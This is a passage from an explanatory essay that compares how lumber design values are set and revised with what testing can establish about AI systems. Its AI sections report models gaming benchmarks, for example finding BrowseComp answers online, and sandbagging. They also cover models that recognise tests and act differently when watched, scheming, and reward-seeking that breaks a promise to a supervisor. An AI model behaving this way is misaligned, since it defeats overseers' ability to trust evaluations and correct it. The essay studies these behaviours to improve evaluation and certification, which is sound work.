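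Technicians then break the boards. To test bending strength, they support a board near its ends and press down at two points until it fails. The span is 17 times the board's depth, or a little over ten feet for a 2x8. They record the knot or sloping grain where each board broke, to check that the sample's flaws are about as bad as the grade permits. If the sample is too good, the analysts can take more boards or scale the results down. They also adjust every result to the same temperature, moisture content and board size, so they can combine results from different widths.

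The next step is to estimate the fifth percentile, the strength that 95 percent of boards in the grade exceed. Since no one can break every board, D1990 requires 75 percent confidence that the estimate is at or below the true value. SPIB's *Design Values for Wood* explains that analysts get the estimate by ranking the test results under a companion standard, D2915.

The reasoning is simplest when the analyst uses the strength of the weakest board in the sample as the estimate. A board chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of being stronger than the true fifth percentile, so the chance that all n boards are stronger is 0.95ⁿ. Otherwise, the weakest board falls below the fifth percentile, and its strength is a safe estimate. The confidence that the estimate is safe is therefore 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 74.97 percent with 27 boards, just short of the required 75 percent, and 76.2 percent with 28,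 so the sample needs at least 28 boards.

A laboratory that broke only 28 boards would have to use the strength of the weakest as its estimate, however bad that board was. Larger samples allow less conservative estimates. With 360 boards, the same kind of calculation allows the analyst to use the fifteenth weakest. A plain estimate of the fifth percentile would use the eighteenth weakest, so the required confidence moves the estimate down three places in the ranking. There is still up to a one-in-four chance that the estimate is too high.

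In the last large step, the analyst reduces the strength estimate to allow for safety and for how long a load lasts. Wood that holds a weight for the minutes a test takes may break under it later, and D1990 defines normal loading as about ten years under the full design load. The analyst divides the estimate by 2.1 for bending and for tension along the grain, and by 1.9 for compression along the grain. Stiffness gets no reduction, and its design value is an average, so about half the boards in a grade are less stiff than the published figure.

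Suppose the fifth percentile for some grade is 3,150 psi. Dividing by 2.1 gives a design value of 1,500 psi. About 5 percent of the boards would break below 3,150 psi in a short test, but far fewer would break below 1,500 psi. NELMA (2024) tells users of its rule book that 95 percent of pieces should exceed the listed strengths, and the division by 2.1 provides a margin beyond that.

The engineer then needs only the board's dimensions. The current bending value for a No. 2 southern pine 2x8 is 925 psi, according to SPIB. D1990 allows 15 percent more for joists that are close together under a shared floor, because neighbouring joists carry some of the load on a weak one. A 2x8 actually measures 1.5 by 7.25 inches. If the joists span 12 feet and are 16 inches apart, the standard beam formula gives a safe load of about 48 pounds per square foot. Designers commonly plan for 50 in a living room,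 including the weight of the floor, so these joists fall slightly short. The engineer would shorten the span, move the joists closer together or choose a better grade.

### What a grade says about a single board

Boards of the same grade vary widely in strength. *Bending Strength and Stiffness of No. 2 Grade Southern Pine Lumber* (França, França and colleagues, 2018) reports breaking tests on 1,223 boards bought from building suppliers, after a certified grader had confirmed that each was No. 2. The 2x4s broke at about 7,400 psi on average, with a standard deviation of about a third of that, but the design value calculated from the same boards was about 1,620 psi. A typical board was more than four times as strong as its design value because that value has to be safe for the weak boards that a grader cannot pick out.

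Machine grading reduces this waste. Kretschmann and Green call stiffness "an imperfect predictor of strength", so analysts base a machine grade's strength on a line set below the average strength at each stiffness, which nearly all the boards exceed. In one example, that line gives 5,040 psi for the least stiff boards in a grade, and dividing by 2.1 yields a design value of 2,400 psi. The grade is named 2400f–2.0E for its bending value in psi and its average stiffness in millions of psi.

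At least once a day, mills with grading machines also test the strength of a sample of boards by loading them to twice the design stress or more. If too many break, the mill tests a second sample, and if that fails too, it stops production and relabels the lumber. The Canadian Wood Council's *Lumber properties* explains that these checks, together with a stiffness reading for every piece, justify higher design strengths than visual grading does. Stiffness also varies less in machine-graded lumber, with a standard deviation of 11 percent of the average in one common type of machine grade, compared with 24 percent in the visually graded 2x4s that França and colleagues tested.

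Design values are also less reliable for one batch of lumber than for a whole region's output. SPIB warns that lumber from a particular place may lie at the extremes of the range, and that nobody tests each lot. França and colleagues cite an extreme case, a 2006 study in which 40 percent of the No. 2 2x4s and 57 percent of the No. 2 2x6s from a 19-year-old pine plantation did not reach the required bending value. Trees that grow fast and are cut young contain a lot of juvenile wood, the weaker wood near the centre of the trunk.

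Weak boards may also arrive together. Evans and colleagues found that boards from the same lot tended to have similar stiffness. If strength follows the same pattern, a floor framed from one bundle could have several weak joists side by side, and each would get less support from the joists next to it than the 15 percent allowance is based on. A builder's lumber may also include the few boards that a mill has graded wrongly, whereas an agency supervisor regraded the test samples.

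### The southern pine revision

The 1991 design values reflected the trees and mills of the 1980s. To check whether southern pine was changing, SPIB began taking portable equipment to mills in 1994 and measuring the stiffness of about 400 No. 2 2x4s a year. According to Building Design+Construction's *Process leads to new design values for southern pine*, the results never reached the level that would have required further tests in 17 years of monitoring. But the general trend suggested a change, as did informal reports from outside. In November 2010, the Board of Review approved a plan to test boards to the breaking point again.

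JLC's *Southern Pine Industry Meeting Calls for New Standard-Setting Process* attributes the new tests to complaints from lumber customers in early 2011. The Board had already approved the plan by then, so complaints made then cannot have prompted it.

The new tests showed a clear decline. In SPIB's sample, 10 percent of the 2x4s broke below the minimum strength, twice the permitted 5 percent. Researchers at Mississippi State University ran similar tests and found 6 percent. Still, 60 percent of SPIB's boards held more than double the minimum.

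Measuring stiffness was a poor way to detect this kind of change, because knots reduce strength much more than stiffness. França and colleagues report that the lumber tested around 2010 had more clusters of knots and more sloping grain. They suspect that landowners short of money during the housing slump of 2008–2010 sold low-quality trees, but SPIB did not study the cause.

SPIB considered keeping the old values and tightening the grading rules to exclude the weakest pieces, but concluded that its results did not support that change. Instead, in autumn 2011 it proposed cutting the values for every grade and size by up to 30 percent, with immediate effect, although it had tested only one size and grade.

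### Who objected, and what they changed

The loudest objections came from companies that bought lumber. *Silver Linings*, Shields's article for makers of roof trusses and other building components, lists truss makers, home builders, contractors and lumber dealers among the groups that opposed the plan at a hearing in October 2011. These groups warned that projects would stop while engineers redrew plans, that lumber already in stock would lose value overnight, and that there might not be enough strong lumber to replace it. The chairman-elect of the home builders' association told the Board of Review that immediate cuts would cause chaos in the market, according to *Board Limits Changes to Southern Pine Design Values to 2x4s* in Nation's Building News.

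These groups had money at stake, but one of their technical objections was sound. SPIB was extrapolating from 2x4s to much wider boards. Mississippi State researchers pointed out that modern mills could cut narrow lumber from much smaller logs than before, so the old relationship between size and strength might no longer hold.

Other critics asked whether SPIB should select mills without first dividing the South into regions, or take more boards from fewer mills. Evans and colleagues, at the Forest Products Laboratory, went back to the original In-Grade data, found that regions and mills both made a statistically significant difference, and concluded that the sampling plan had been justified. However, their laboratory had drafted that plan. The critics had also argued that mills had changed since the 1970s, which data from that decade could not confirm or rule out.

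On 11 January 2012 the Board of Review approved the cut in design values only for No. 2 2x4s, and the next day it added the lower grades of that size. It urged SPIB to test the other sizes quickly and delayed the cut until 1 June, when the bending value for a No. 2 2x4 fell from 1,500 to 1,050 psi and its stiffness value from 1.6 to 1.4 million psi.

SPIB and Timber Products Inspection, another grading agency, then broke more than 7,400 boards, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *New Design Values*. SPIB withdrew its first submission in October 2012 because its figures did not match those of the Forest Products Laboratory. *New Southern Pine Design Values Set For Review in January 2013* (Kinney, 2012) traces the differences to rounding. The Board approved new values for all sizes and grades on 30 January 2013, and they took effect on 1 June.

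The full tests partly supported the objectors. Timber Processing (2012) reports a few small increases, and smaller reductions for wider boards and higher grades than for No. 2 2x4s. Some of the 2x4 values from the year before also went back up slightly. The table shows bending values for No. 2 southern pine. The 2013 figure for 2x8s comes from SPIB, and the others are rounded conversions of metric figures in França and colleagues.

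| Size | Before June 2012 | From June 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x4 | 1,500 psi | 1,100 psi | −27% |
| 2x6 | 1,250 psi | 1,000 psi | −20% |
| 2x8 | 1,200 psi | 925 psi | −23% |

Under the old value, the 12-foot joists in the earlier example could have carried about 63 pounds per square foot instead of 48. The revision also put southern pine behind a major competitor, spruce-pine-fir. The Southern Forest Products Association's *No.2 Design Value Comparisons by Species* (2013) lists a bending value of 1,050 psi for a No. 2 2x8 of spruce-pine-fir, which is below southern pine's old value but above its new one. The revision changed southern pine's values for tension and for compression along the grain too, but not those for shear, compression across the grain, or machine-graded lumber.

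### Houses already built

STRUCTURE magazine told designers that the new values applied only to new construction. It said that a building that met the code when it received its permit still complied, and that its integrity had not changed. The legal point is clear enough, but the wood in a house framed in 2010 may well have come from the same weaker supply that SPIB tested.

The 2013 design value for a No. 2 2x4, 1,100 psi, implies a fifth-percentile strength of about 2,310 psi (1,100 times 2.1). An engineer who had used the old value of 1,500 psi would have expected a board at that percentile to hold 2.1 times its design stress in a short test. If the boards resembled those that SPIB broke, the margin was only about 1.5 (2,310 divided by 1,500).

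That still leaves a margin, and houses have others. At a meeting in Atlanta in November 2011, producers, builders and researchers listed reasons why a frame is stronger than its separate boards, including the sheathing, the wallboard and the number of joists that share a load. Many of those present wanted the cuts delayed, but tests of whole floors and houses in the 1970s had also supported that conclusion.

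Engineers assigned different strengths to a 2x4 marked No. 2 in 2011 and one marked the same way in 2014, but the two look the same because the grading rules and the stamp did not change. The stamp need not include a date, so anyone assessing an old frame has to find out from other records when it was built.

### Watching for the next change

The lumber seems to have improved since then. The boards that França and colleagues broke met the pre-2012 bending values, outright or after rounding, although the average stiffness of the 2x4s and 2x6s was below the old value. The sample, which covered 15 of the 18 growing regions, suggests that the decline in strength was temporary. SPIB interprets its own later tests more cautiously, as confirming that the 2013 values are appropriate, and the Southern Forest Products Association's *Resource Design Values* still describes those values as the most recent.

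Under the monitoring rules in D1990, an agency must act on a significant fall in strength but does not have to act on a rise. It may change the grade description, how mills process the wood or which trees they may use, but it must then run tests to show that the change worked. Otherwise it must work out new design values.

SPIB now breaks boards as part of its regular monitoring. Mills send lumber to its laboratory in Pensacola, Florida, because the equipment is too large to move. SPIB tests No. 2 2x4s most often, because they are the most likely to show a change, and 2x8s less often. For any species group with annual production above a billion board feet, the 2016 edition of D1990 requires destructive tests on at least one size and grade every five years. A decline as short as the one França and colleagues attribute to the housing slump could begin and end between two tests. A task group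 began revising the monitoring rules in February 2026, according to ASTM's *Revision of D1990-25 Standard Practice for Establishing Allowable Properties* (2026). Its first job, at the Board of Review's request, was to add a statement of the purpose of monitoring.

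## What testing can and cannot establish about an AI system

Researchers can judge unbroken boards by breaking a fair sample from a definite population, such as all the No. 2 southern pine that mills in the South produce. The results apply to boards in use because a board bends in a laboratory much as it does under a floor and cannot react to being tested. The southern pine revision showed how much the results depend on the population, which had changed while the design values stayed the same.

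Tests of AI models use a sample of behaviour to predict the rest, just as lumber tests use a sample of boards. AI tests meet the conditions for this kind of prediction less well, and they often have to rule out failures that are much rarer than a weak board.

### Ruling out rare failures

Suppose testers run a model through n trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To say with 95 percent confidence that failures are rarer than p, the testers need that chance to be 5 percent or less, which takes about 3/p trials. Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one trial fails, the testers need about 47,000 trials in all to support the 1-in-10,000 claim.

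Failure rates this low matter for a large service. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If one user in a million met a serious failure each week, that would be 1,200 people. Most users send more than one message, so the failure rate per message would have to be below one in a million to keep the number at 1,200.

The same kind of formula gave a minimum of 28 boards for estimating the fifth percentile of strength. So few tests are enough for lumber partly because each broken board yields a measurement of strength, and analysts can divide the estimate by 2.1 for safety. An AI safety trial usually yields only a pass or a fail. A model's refusal of a dangerous request does not show how close the model came to complying, and nobody knows what divisor would provide a safety margin.

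The 3/p rule also assumes independent trials. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios and run each one 100 times. If the model nearly always does the same thing within a scenario, the 30,000 trials contain about as much information as 300, which can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement about statistics for AI evaluation, gives an example of this difference. A group of language models averaged about 83 percent on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on repeats of the same table question than on repeats of the same logic question, but their results varied more between different table questions. Testers would therefore learn more from asking a new table question than from repeating an old one.

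Boards are not fully independent either, since those from the same lot tend to be alike. But a weak board affects one floor, whereas all the users of an AI service may be using copies of one model and so be exposed to the same flaw.

### Test questions and real requests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on those particular questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. When NIST compared 22 models on three common benchmarks, its estimates of generalized accuracy were less certain because they had to allow for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

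Even generalized accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark, which may not resemble what users ask. Experts can't easily correct for this by judging which questions are hard. On a benchmark of advanced science questions, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

Framing lumber has few uses, and the span tables cover most of them. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on what AI could learn from standards in other industries, attributes the slow arrival of AI standards partly to the variety of applications and the lack of an agreed definition of AI. A general-purpose model may draft contracts and write software, and its customers keep finding new uses, so no one has a complete list of its tasks from which to draw a random sample.

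Some users also look for ways to make an AI system fail, whereas nobody searches a house for its weakest joist and loads it until it breaks. NIST (2026), a draft published in November, classifies such attacks and the defences against them. A sample of ordinary requests would contain few attacks or none. If somebody publishes an attack that works, the failure rate can rise sharply even though the model has not changed.

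Test questions can also leak into developers' training data. A model trained on a benchmark's questions, or just on its format, may score higher than it would on unfamiliar questions. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping questions private. In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the programme as grading models on exclusive data. It will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

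Keeping a test secret during training isn't always enough to protect it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had gotten around BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to measure skill at finding information on the web. The model inferred from the unusually specific questions that they came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and used that same skill to find the answers online. The Decoder reports that it obtained all 1,266 of them.

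### Abilities that testers miss

A testing machine will break a board even if the technician has little skill, but an AI model may fail a task either because it lacks the ability or because the testers asked in the wrong way. Elicitation is the evaluators' term for bringing out a model's abilities. It includes rewording instructions, giving the model more time to reason, and deciding whether to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse.

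The wording of a prompt can greatly affect a model's test results. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. A certifier who used the same prompts for every developer's model would appear to treat them equally but might badly underestimate what some of them can do.

Too much adjustment causes the opposite error, a score that is too high. This happens when testers keep rewording a prompt until the model does well on a set of questions, then report the score on those same questions. *Best Practice* (2026), a publication of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science written by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends that testers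 divide the questions into three sets. They explore with perhaps two to five questions, use 70 to 80 percent of the rest for adjustments, and don't look at the remaining 20 to 30 percent until the final run.

Success on an ability test is therefore more informative than failure, because a model that completes a task can clearly do it. When a model fails, testers know only that their methods did not get it to succeed, and somebody with more money or better prompts may do so later. This is a problem for safety certificates because the most important claims are often negative, such as that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. Researchers have also studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. This would make a failed test even less informative.

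### Models that recognise tests

"Evaluation awareness" is researchers' term for a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It means that something in the model's output or internal activity distinguishes the two situations, and it does not imply consciousness.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about where they came from. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect record gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best.

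An earlier experiment, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine models. Li and colleagues report that its best overall score was 0.83, rising to 0.95 for transcripts in which an AI system used tools to carry out a task. They also found that all the models they compared tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, whatever the setting, so part of a score in this kind of experiment may reflect writing style. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in the answers.

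A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. To check for unprompted recognition, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which convert a model's internal activity into English explanations. The explanations contained signs of test recognition on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16 percent of cases in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions such as deleting important files. The model's output in the destructive-action test never mentioned being tested. The explanations contained the same signs in under 1 percent of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them for training.

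The evidence is more mixed on whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, edited the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The model took more covert actions when they removed thoughts about being tested and fewer when they inserted such thoughts. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a later study by Knecht and colleagues, in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of models with publicly available weights. It also cites work in which researchers altered models' internal activity instead, and the size and even the direction of the effect varied by model.

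Ordinary test scores cannot show whether an AI system behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues prove this in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) with two imaginary models. One behaves well whenever the situation looks like a test and badly whenever it looks like real use. The other behaves well half the time in both. If half the trials look like tests and half look like real use, both models average 50 percent. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to score the two kinds of trial separately and compare the results.

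The paper gives an example of what this could mean for a safety limit. Suppose a model schemes against its users in 5 percent of test runs, and the limit for real use is 10 percent. If other experiments indicate that the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is about 25 percent, and the model fails a limit it seemed to meet easily. The 20 points are an assumption, but the example shows why a certifier would need to know the gap between testing and real use as well as the test score. According to the paper, some claims hold despite this gap. For example, a test that catches a model deceiving someone still proves that the model is capable of deception.

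Making tests more realistic should make them harder for a model to recognize, though it may not help where it is needed most. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used records of staff at Britain's AI Security Institute coding with Claude as examples of real use. It also explains why it may be impossible to keep models from recognizing some tests. Many of the dangers arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody currently gives to AI models, so a model that knows something about its circumstances could reasonably infer that such a task was a test.

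Experience after release can fill part of this gap. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Using that evidence was sensible, but a certifier who has to decide before release will not have it.

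### Behaviour aimed at the grader

A model may also do well in safety tests because its training has taught it to satisfy a grader. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what the developer intends, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader seems to reward. As long as both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model has learned.

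Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

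A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9 percent of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Each figure comes from about 300 trials. The late version was therefore much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader, and a certifier whose test plainly rewarded honesty might have seen only the 9 percent rate.

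The team also checked the method on models whose aims it knew, by training three copies of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leadership. The method correctly identified each copy's aim on short programming tasks. When the researchers told models about the grader's preferences in a prompt, some treated the information as a test and chose the answer they expected an evaluator to want. This was one reason the team used training documents to convey the preferences instead.

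These results come from unfinished versions of one model, and the trend during training was stronger on some tasks than on others. Safety training might have reduced the effect in the finished model. It might also have taught the model more about what graders favour, in which case its test scores would improve more than its behaviour elsewhere.

### Looking for the equivalent of a knot

A lumber grader can see a large knot at the edge of a joist without breaking the joist, and researchers know why such a knot weakens the wood and by roughly how much. An AI inspector would benefit from a similar visible feature in the model itself, one that makes failure more likely for a known reason.

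The easiest evidence to check is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A plan to cheat in that reasoning is valuable evidence, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the model is not cheating. Højmark and colleagues note that models can act on what they have learned about a grader without mentioning it, and that the reasoning often matches the final action poorly. Anthropic's results on test recognition suggest the same.

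Interpretability researchers study the patterns of activity inside a model that produce its answers, and they have begun to find causes as well as correlations. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differed between training tasks that were easy to cheat on and those that were hard to cheat on. When researchers pushed that activity away from the pattern that represented the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This resembles what lumber researchers know about knots, because in both cases experiments link an internal feature to an effect.

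The link is still much looser than in wood. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied test recognition in six models with publicly available weights and found that the models' internal representations, their statements, and their responses when researchers altered those representations did not consistently match. Interpretability tools also miss a lot. The blog mpt.solutions describes an experiment in which an auditor searched a model for a hidden motivation. The auditor found it 12 to 15 percent of the time with Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, compared with less than 3 percent using other interpretability tools. That is an improvement, but a miss rate of at least 85 percent would be far too high for inspecting lumber for edge knots.

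Training records are another candidate. An auditor could look at which behaviours a developer rewarded, and could test saved versions of the model from different stages. In the o3 experiment, comparing an early version with a late one revealed a trend that testing the finished model alone could not have. Li and colleagues cite another example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. An auditor can use such records to notice that something has changed, but nobody has a formula, like the strength ratio for knots, that converts the change into a failure rate.

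Lumber researchers got their formulas by breaking tens of thousands of boards. The nearest AI equivalent is the model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known fault so they can check whether a method detects it. The three copies of gpt-oss-120b served this purpose. Researchers also trained another model to add certain labels to its Python code during tests but not in ordinary use, so the labels showed when it recognized a test even if it did not mention it. If inspectors had hundreds of such models, they could measure how often each method worked. They would still have to show that planted faults resemble those that arise by accident.

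Outside inspectors would also need access to the model's internals and training history, which developers normally keep secret. Brundage and colleagues include both in their proposal for audits. At the highest of their four levels of assurance, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

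### Official guidance on evaluation

Official guidance has improved how evaluators run tests but does not yet set a passing standard. In January 2026 NIST released a draft on benchmark tests that a computer can score. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It also states that such tests cannot meet every aim of AI evaluation. NIST intended the practices to be voluntary and asked for comments on which were established and which were only emerging.

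The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the international network's document in July. The document builds on the NIST draft and is aimed at outside evaluators. Under its guidance, evaluators should define exactly what they are measuring, make test conditions resemble the intended use, and keep full records of each run. If a model's output states that it is in a test, they should report this and discuss how it might affect the results. If the output doesn't mention a test, they should not assume that the model has failed to recognise it. The network regards measuring unspoken recognition as an open research problem.

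The network's guidance mainly covers tests of ability. It leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, attempts to break its safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Two evaluators who follow it could therefore run equally careful tests and reach different conclusions about whether a model was safe. By contrast, D1990, the standard for lumber design values, fixes the steps from sampling to the final safety reduction, so two laboratories that follow it should arrive at similar figures for the same wood.

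NIST has since taken up some of the missing subjects. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft NIST published in November 2026, covers how to measure uplift, the extra help an AI system gives people beyond what they could get from, say, an internet search. The draft is open for comment until 22 February. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, in some titles that would once have said "AI".) An earlier publication, NIST AI 800-4, reports NIST's findings on current practices and challenges after an AI system is in use.

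The White House has its own voluntary framework for testing advanced models. In August, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials said the framework was final but did not release the document or disclose its measures or the date when companies would start using it. A grade stamp is useful to an engineer because anyone can look up what No. 2 means, but customers could not look up what it means for a model to pass tests under an unpublished framework.

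### Narrow uses and the mammography trial

Defenders of AI certification can reply that nobody has to certify a model for every use. A joist has one job, and an AI system with one job may be nearly as easy to test. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, takes this approach. Instead of one test for all systems, it sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests for their own purposes.

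Breast cancer screening is a good example of what testing can establish. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their X-rays read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. The radiologists using AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, AI also cut the work of reading the X-rays by 44 percent.

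Several things made this measurement possible. The women screened were the population the system was meant to serve, and random assignment made the two groups alike in other respects. Doctors agree on what counts as a missed cancer, and many of the cancers that screening misses are found before the next appointment, so the researchers could count the system's mistakes as well as its successes. The trial also tested the system in actual use, on X-rays of patients whose treatment depended on the results.

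The researchers also tested whether screening with AI was at least as good as the existing method, which misses about a quarter of cancers. That is easier to establish than whether failures are rarer than one in a million. Even in a trial of this size, rarer outcomes were harder to measure. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could have been due to chance.

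A company could test a language model in a similar way if the model had one well-defined task. An insurer that wanted to use a model to sort claims could have it sort 3,000 drawn at random from the previous month, then ask experienced staff to check every result. If they found no serious errors, the insurer could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of such errors was below 1 in 1,000 for claims of that kind. The model would probably not respond to the claims as a test, since they would be real and in their usual form. If the insurer later wanted the same model to negotiate with customers, it would need a new test, because the first result would not apply.

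## What a certificate covers and when it stops applying

An insurer that has tested a model on last month's claims knows how that model, with those instructions, handles claims of that kind. If the developer replaces the model a month later, the result may no longer hold, even if the test was careful. The second premise of the argument from precedent is that people are using the same thing that was certified. Whether that is true depends on what the certificate covers and what people have changed since it was issued.

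### Pieces, types, processes and organisations

A certificate can cover a single object, as a laboratory's report on a diamond does, or a type of product. Underwriters Laboratories tests a few samples of a toaster, and its mark then goes on every toaster the manufacturer builds to the same design. Other certificates cover a process. The HT mark on lumber, for example, means that the wood was heat-treated, which under NIST's standard requires at least 30 minutes at a core temperature of 56 °C. Nobody can see this by looking at the board, so the mark's reliability depends on how well the operator controls the heating chamber. Certificates for organisations usually confirm that a company has a system for managing an area such as quality or security, and follows it.

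The grade mark applies to a single board, because a grader has examined that board. But the board's design values come from tests on other boards of its grade, and the outside agency mostly checks the mill's grading process. An engineer who relies on the mark therefore relies on the grader's inspection, the tests, and the agency's checks.

An AI model, unlike a board, is easy to copy exactly, so a test of one copy applies to the others. Anyone with access to the file can confirm that a copy matches the tested one by computing a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. Most customers can't do this, because the model runs on the developer's computers. The hash also covers only the model, not the rest of the system that customers use.

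### Resawn, trimmed and reused boards

Under section 7.3.7 of PS 20, a graded board loses its grade and design values if it is ripped (cut narrower), resawn (cut thinner) or surfaced (planed). The old mark has to come off, and the new piece has to be graded again before it can be used in a structure.

The main reason is that a knot stays the same size when the board is cut narrower, so it takes up a larger share of the remaining wood. It may also end up at an edge, where it weakens the board most. Structural Building Components Magazine (2009) gives an extreme example. A Select Structural 2x10 may have a 2⅝-inch knot on the centreline of its wide face. If a carpenter rips the board to 5½ inches, the width of a 2x6, that knot can end up at the edge. No. 2 grade allows an edge knot of only 1⅞ inches in a 2x6, so the new board would be a No. 3.

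The strength-ratio formula gives the same result. If the knot counts at its full width, the ratio is (1 − 2.625/5.5)², or about 27 percent. That is just above the 26 percent minimum for No. 3 and well below the 65 percent minimum for the original grade.

Surfacing removes less wood, but a joist's bending strength depends on the square of its depth and its stiffness on the cube. Planing a quarter of an inch off the 7¼-inch depth of a 2x8 lowers its strength by about 7 percent and its stiffness by about 10 percent, even if the knots make no difference.

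Trimming a board's length is much less serious, and ALSC's regulations allow a board to keep its mark if no more than two feet is removed. A cut across the board doesn't change the cross-section, so each remaining knot takes up the same share of the width and is just as far from the edge. Truss makers routinely cut lumber to length, and according to Structural Building Components Magazine this seldom harms the grade. The two-foot limit may exist because grading rules restrict some flaws, such as some kinds of wane, to a fraction of the board's length, and these flaws take up a larger share of a shorter board.

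The same regulations prohibit grade-marking lumber again once it has been installed in a structure. A grader cannot see every side of a joist in a finished floor. Removing the joist would expose the hidden faces but leave nail holes and perhaps notches. It may also have carried a heavy load for years, which can weaken wood in ways a grader cannot see.

Under NIST's standard, the seller is also no longer responsible for the lumber's grade once the buyer saws it or even dries it in a kiln. The buyer can complain about the grade only while the lumber is in the form in which the seller shipped it, and must do so within 10 days of receiving it.

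The grade mark lapses when a board is ripped, even if nobody has shown that the board is weaker. Some ripped boards would still make their old grade, but they need a new inspection anyway. The rule is easy to apply because anyone with a tape measure can tell that a 2x10 has become narrower, and a grader can regrade it by eye.

### Five kinds of change to an AI system

A new version of a model is like a different board, because its developer has either trained the old version further or started again. Results for the old version are at most a reason to expect similar results from the new one. The old certificate could still support claims about the developer's methods, and it would still apply for customers who had kept the old version. Customers may not know which version they are using, since some developers offer a general model name that always leads to the newest one.

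Fine-tuning is extra training, often on a customer's own examples, that adapts a model to a task. It is the closest parallel to resawing because most of the original remains but its weak points may have moved. In the o3 experiment, further training on different documents made two copies of the same version behave very differently. A certificate for the original model could still support claims about where that model came from and how its developer trained it, but claims about the fine-tuned model's behaviour would need new tests.

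Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, does not change the model itself. How much of a certificate still applies depends on what the testers tested. If they tried many different instructions and none got the model to write working attack code, that result still has some value under a new prompt. If they tested only a customer service assistant as its owner had set it up, the result may no longer hold under a new prompt.

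Brundage and colleagues call this kind of problem configuration drift. Their examples include relaxing a filter, replacing one safety classifier with another, and sending some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. An auditor's results could be out of date even if the model they tested stayed in use throughout.

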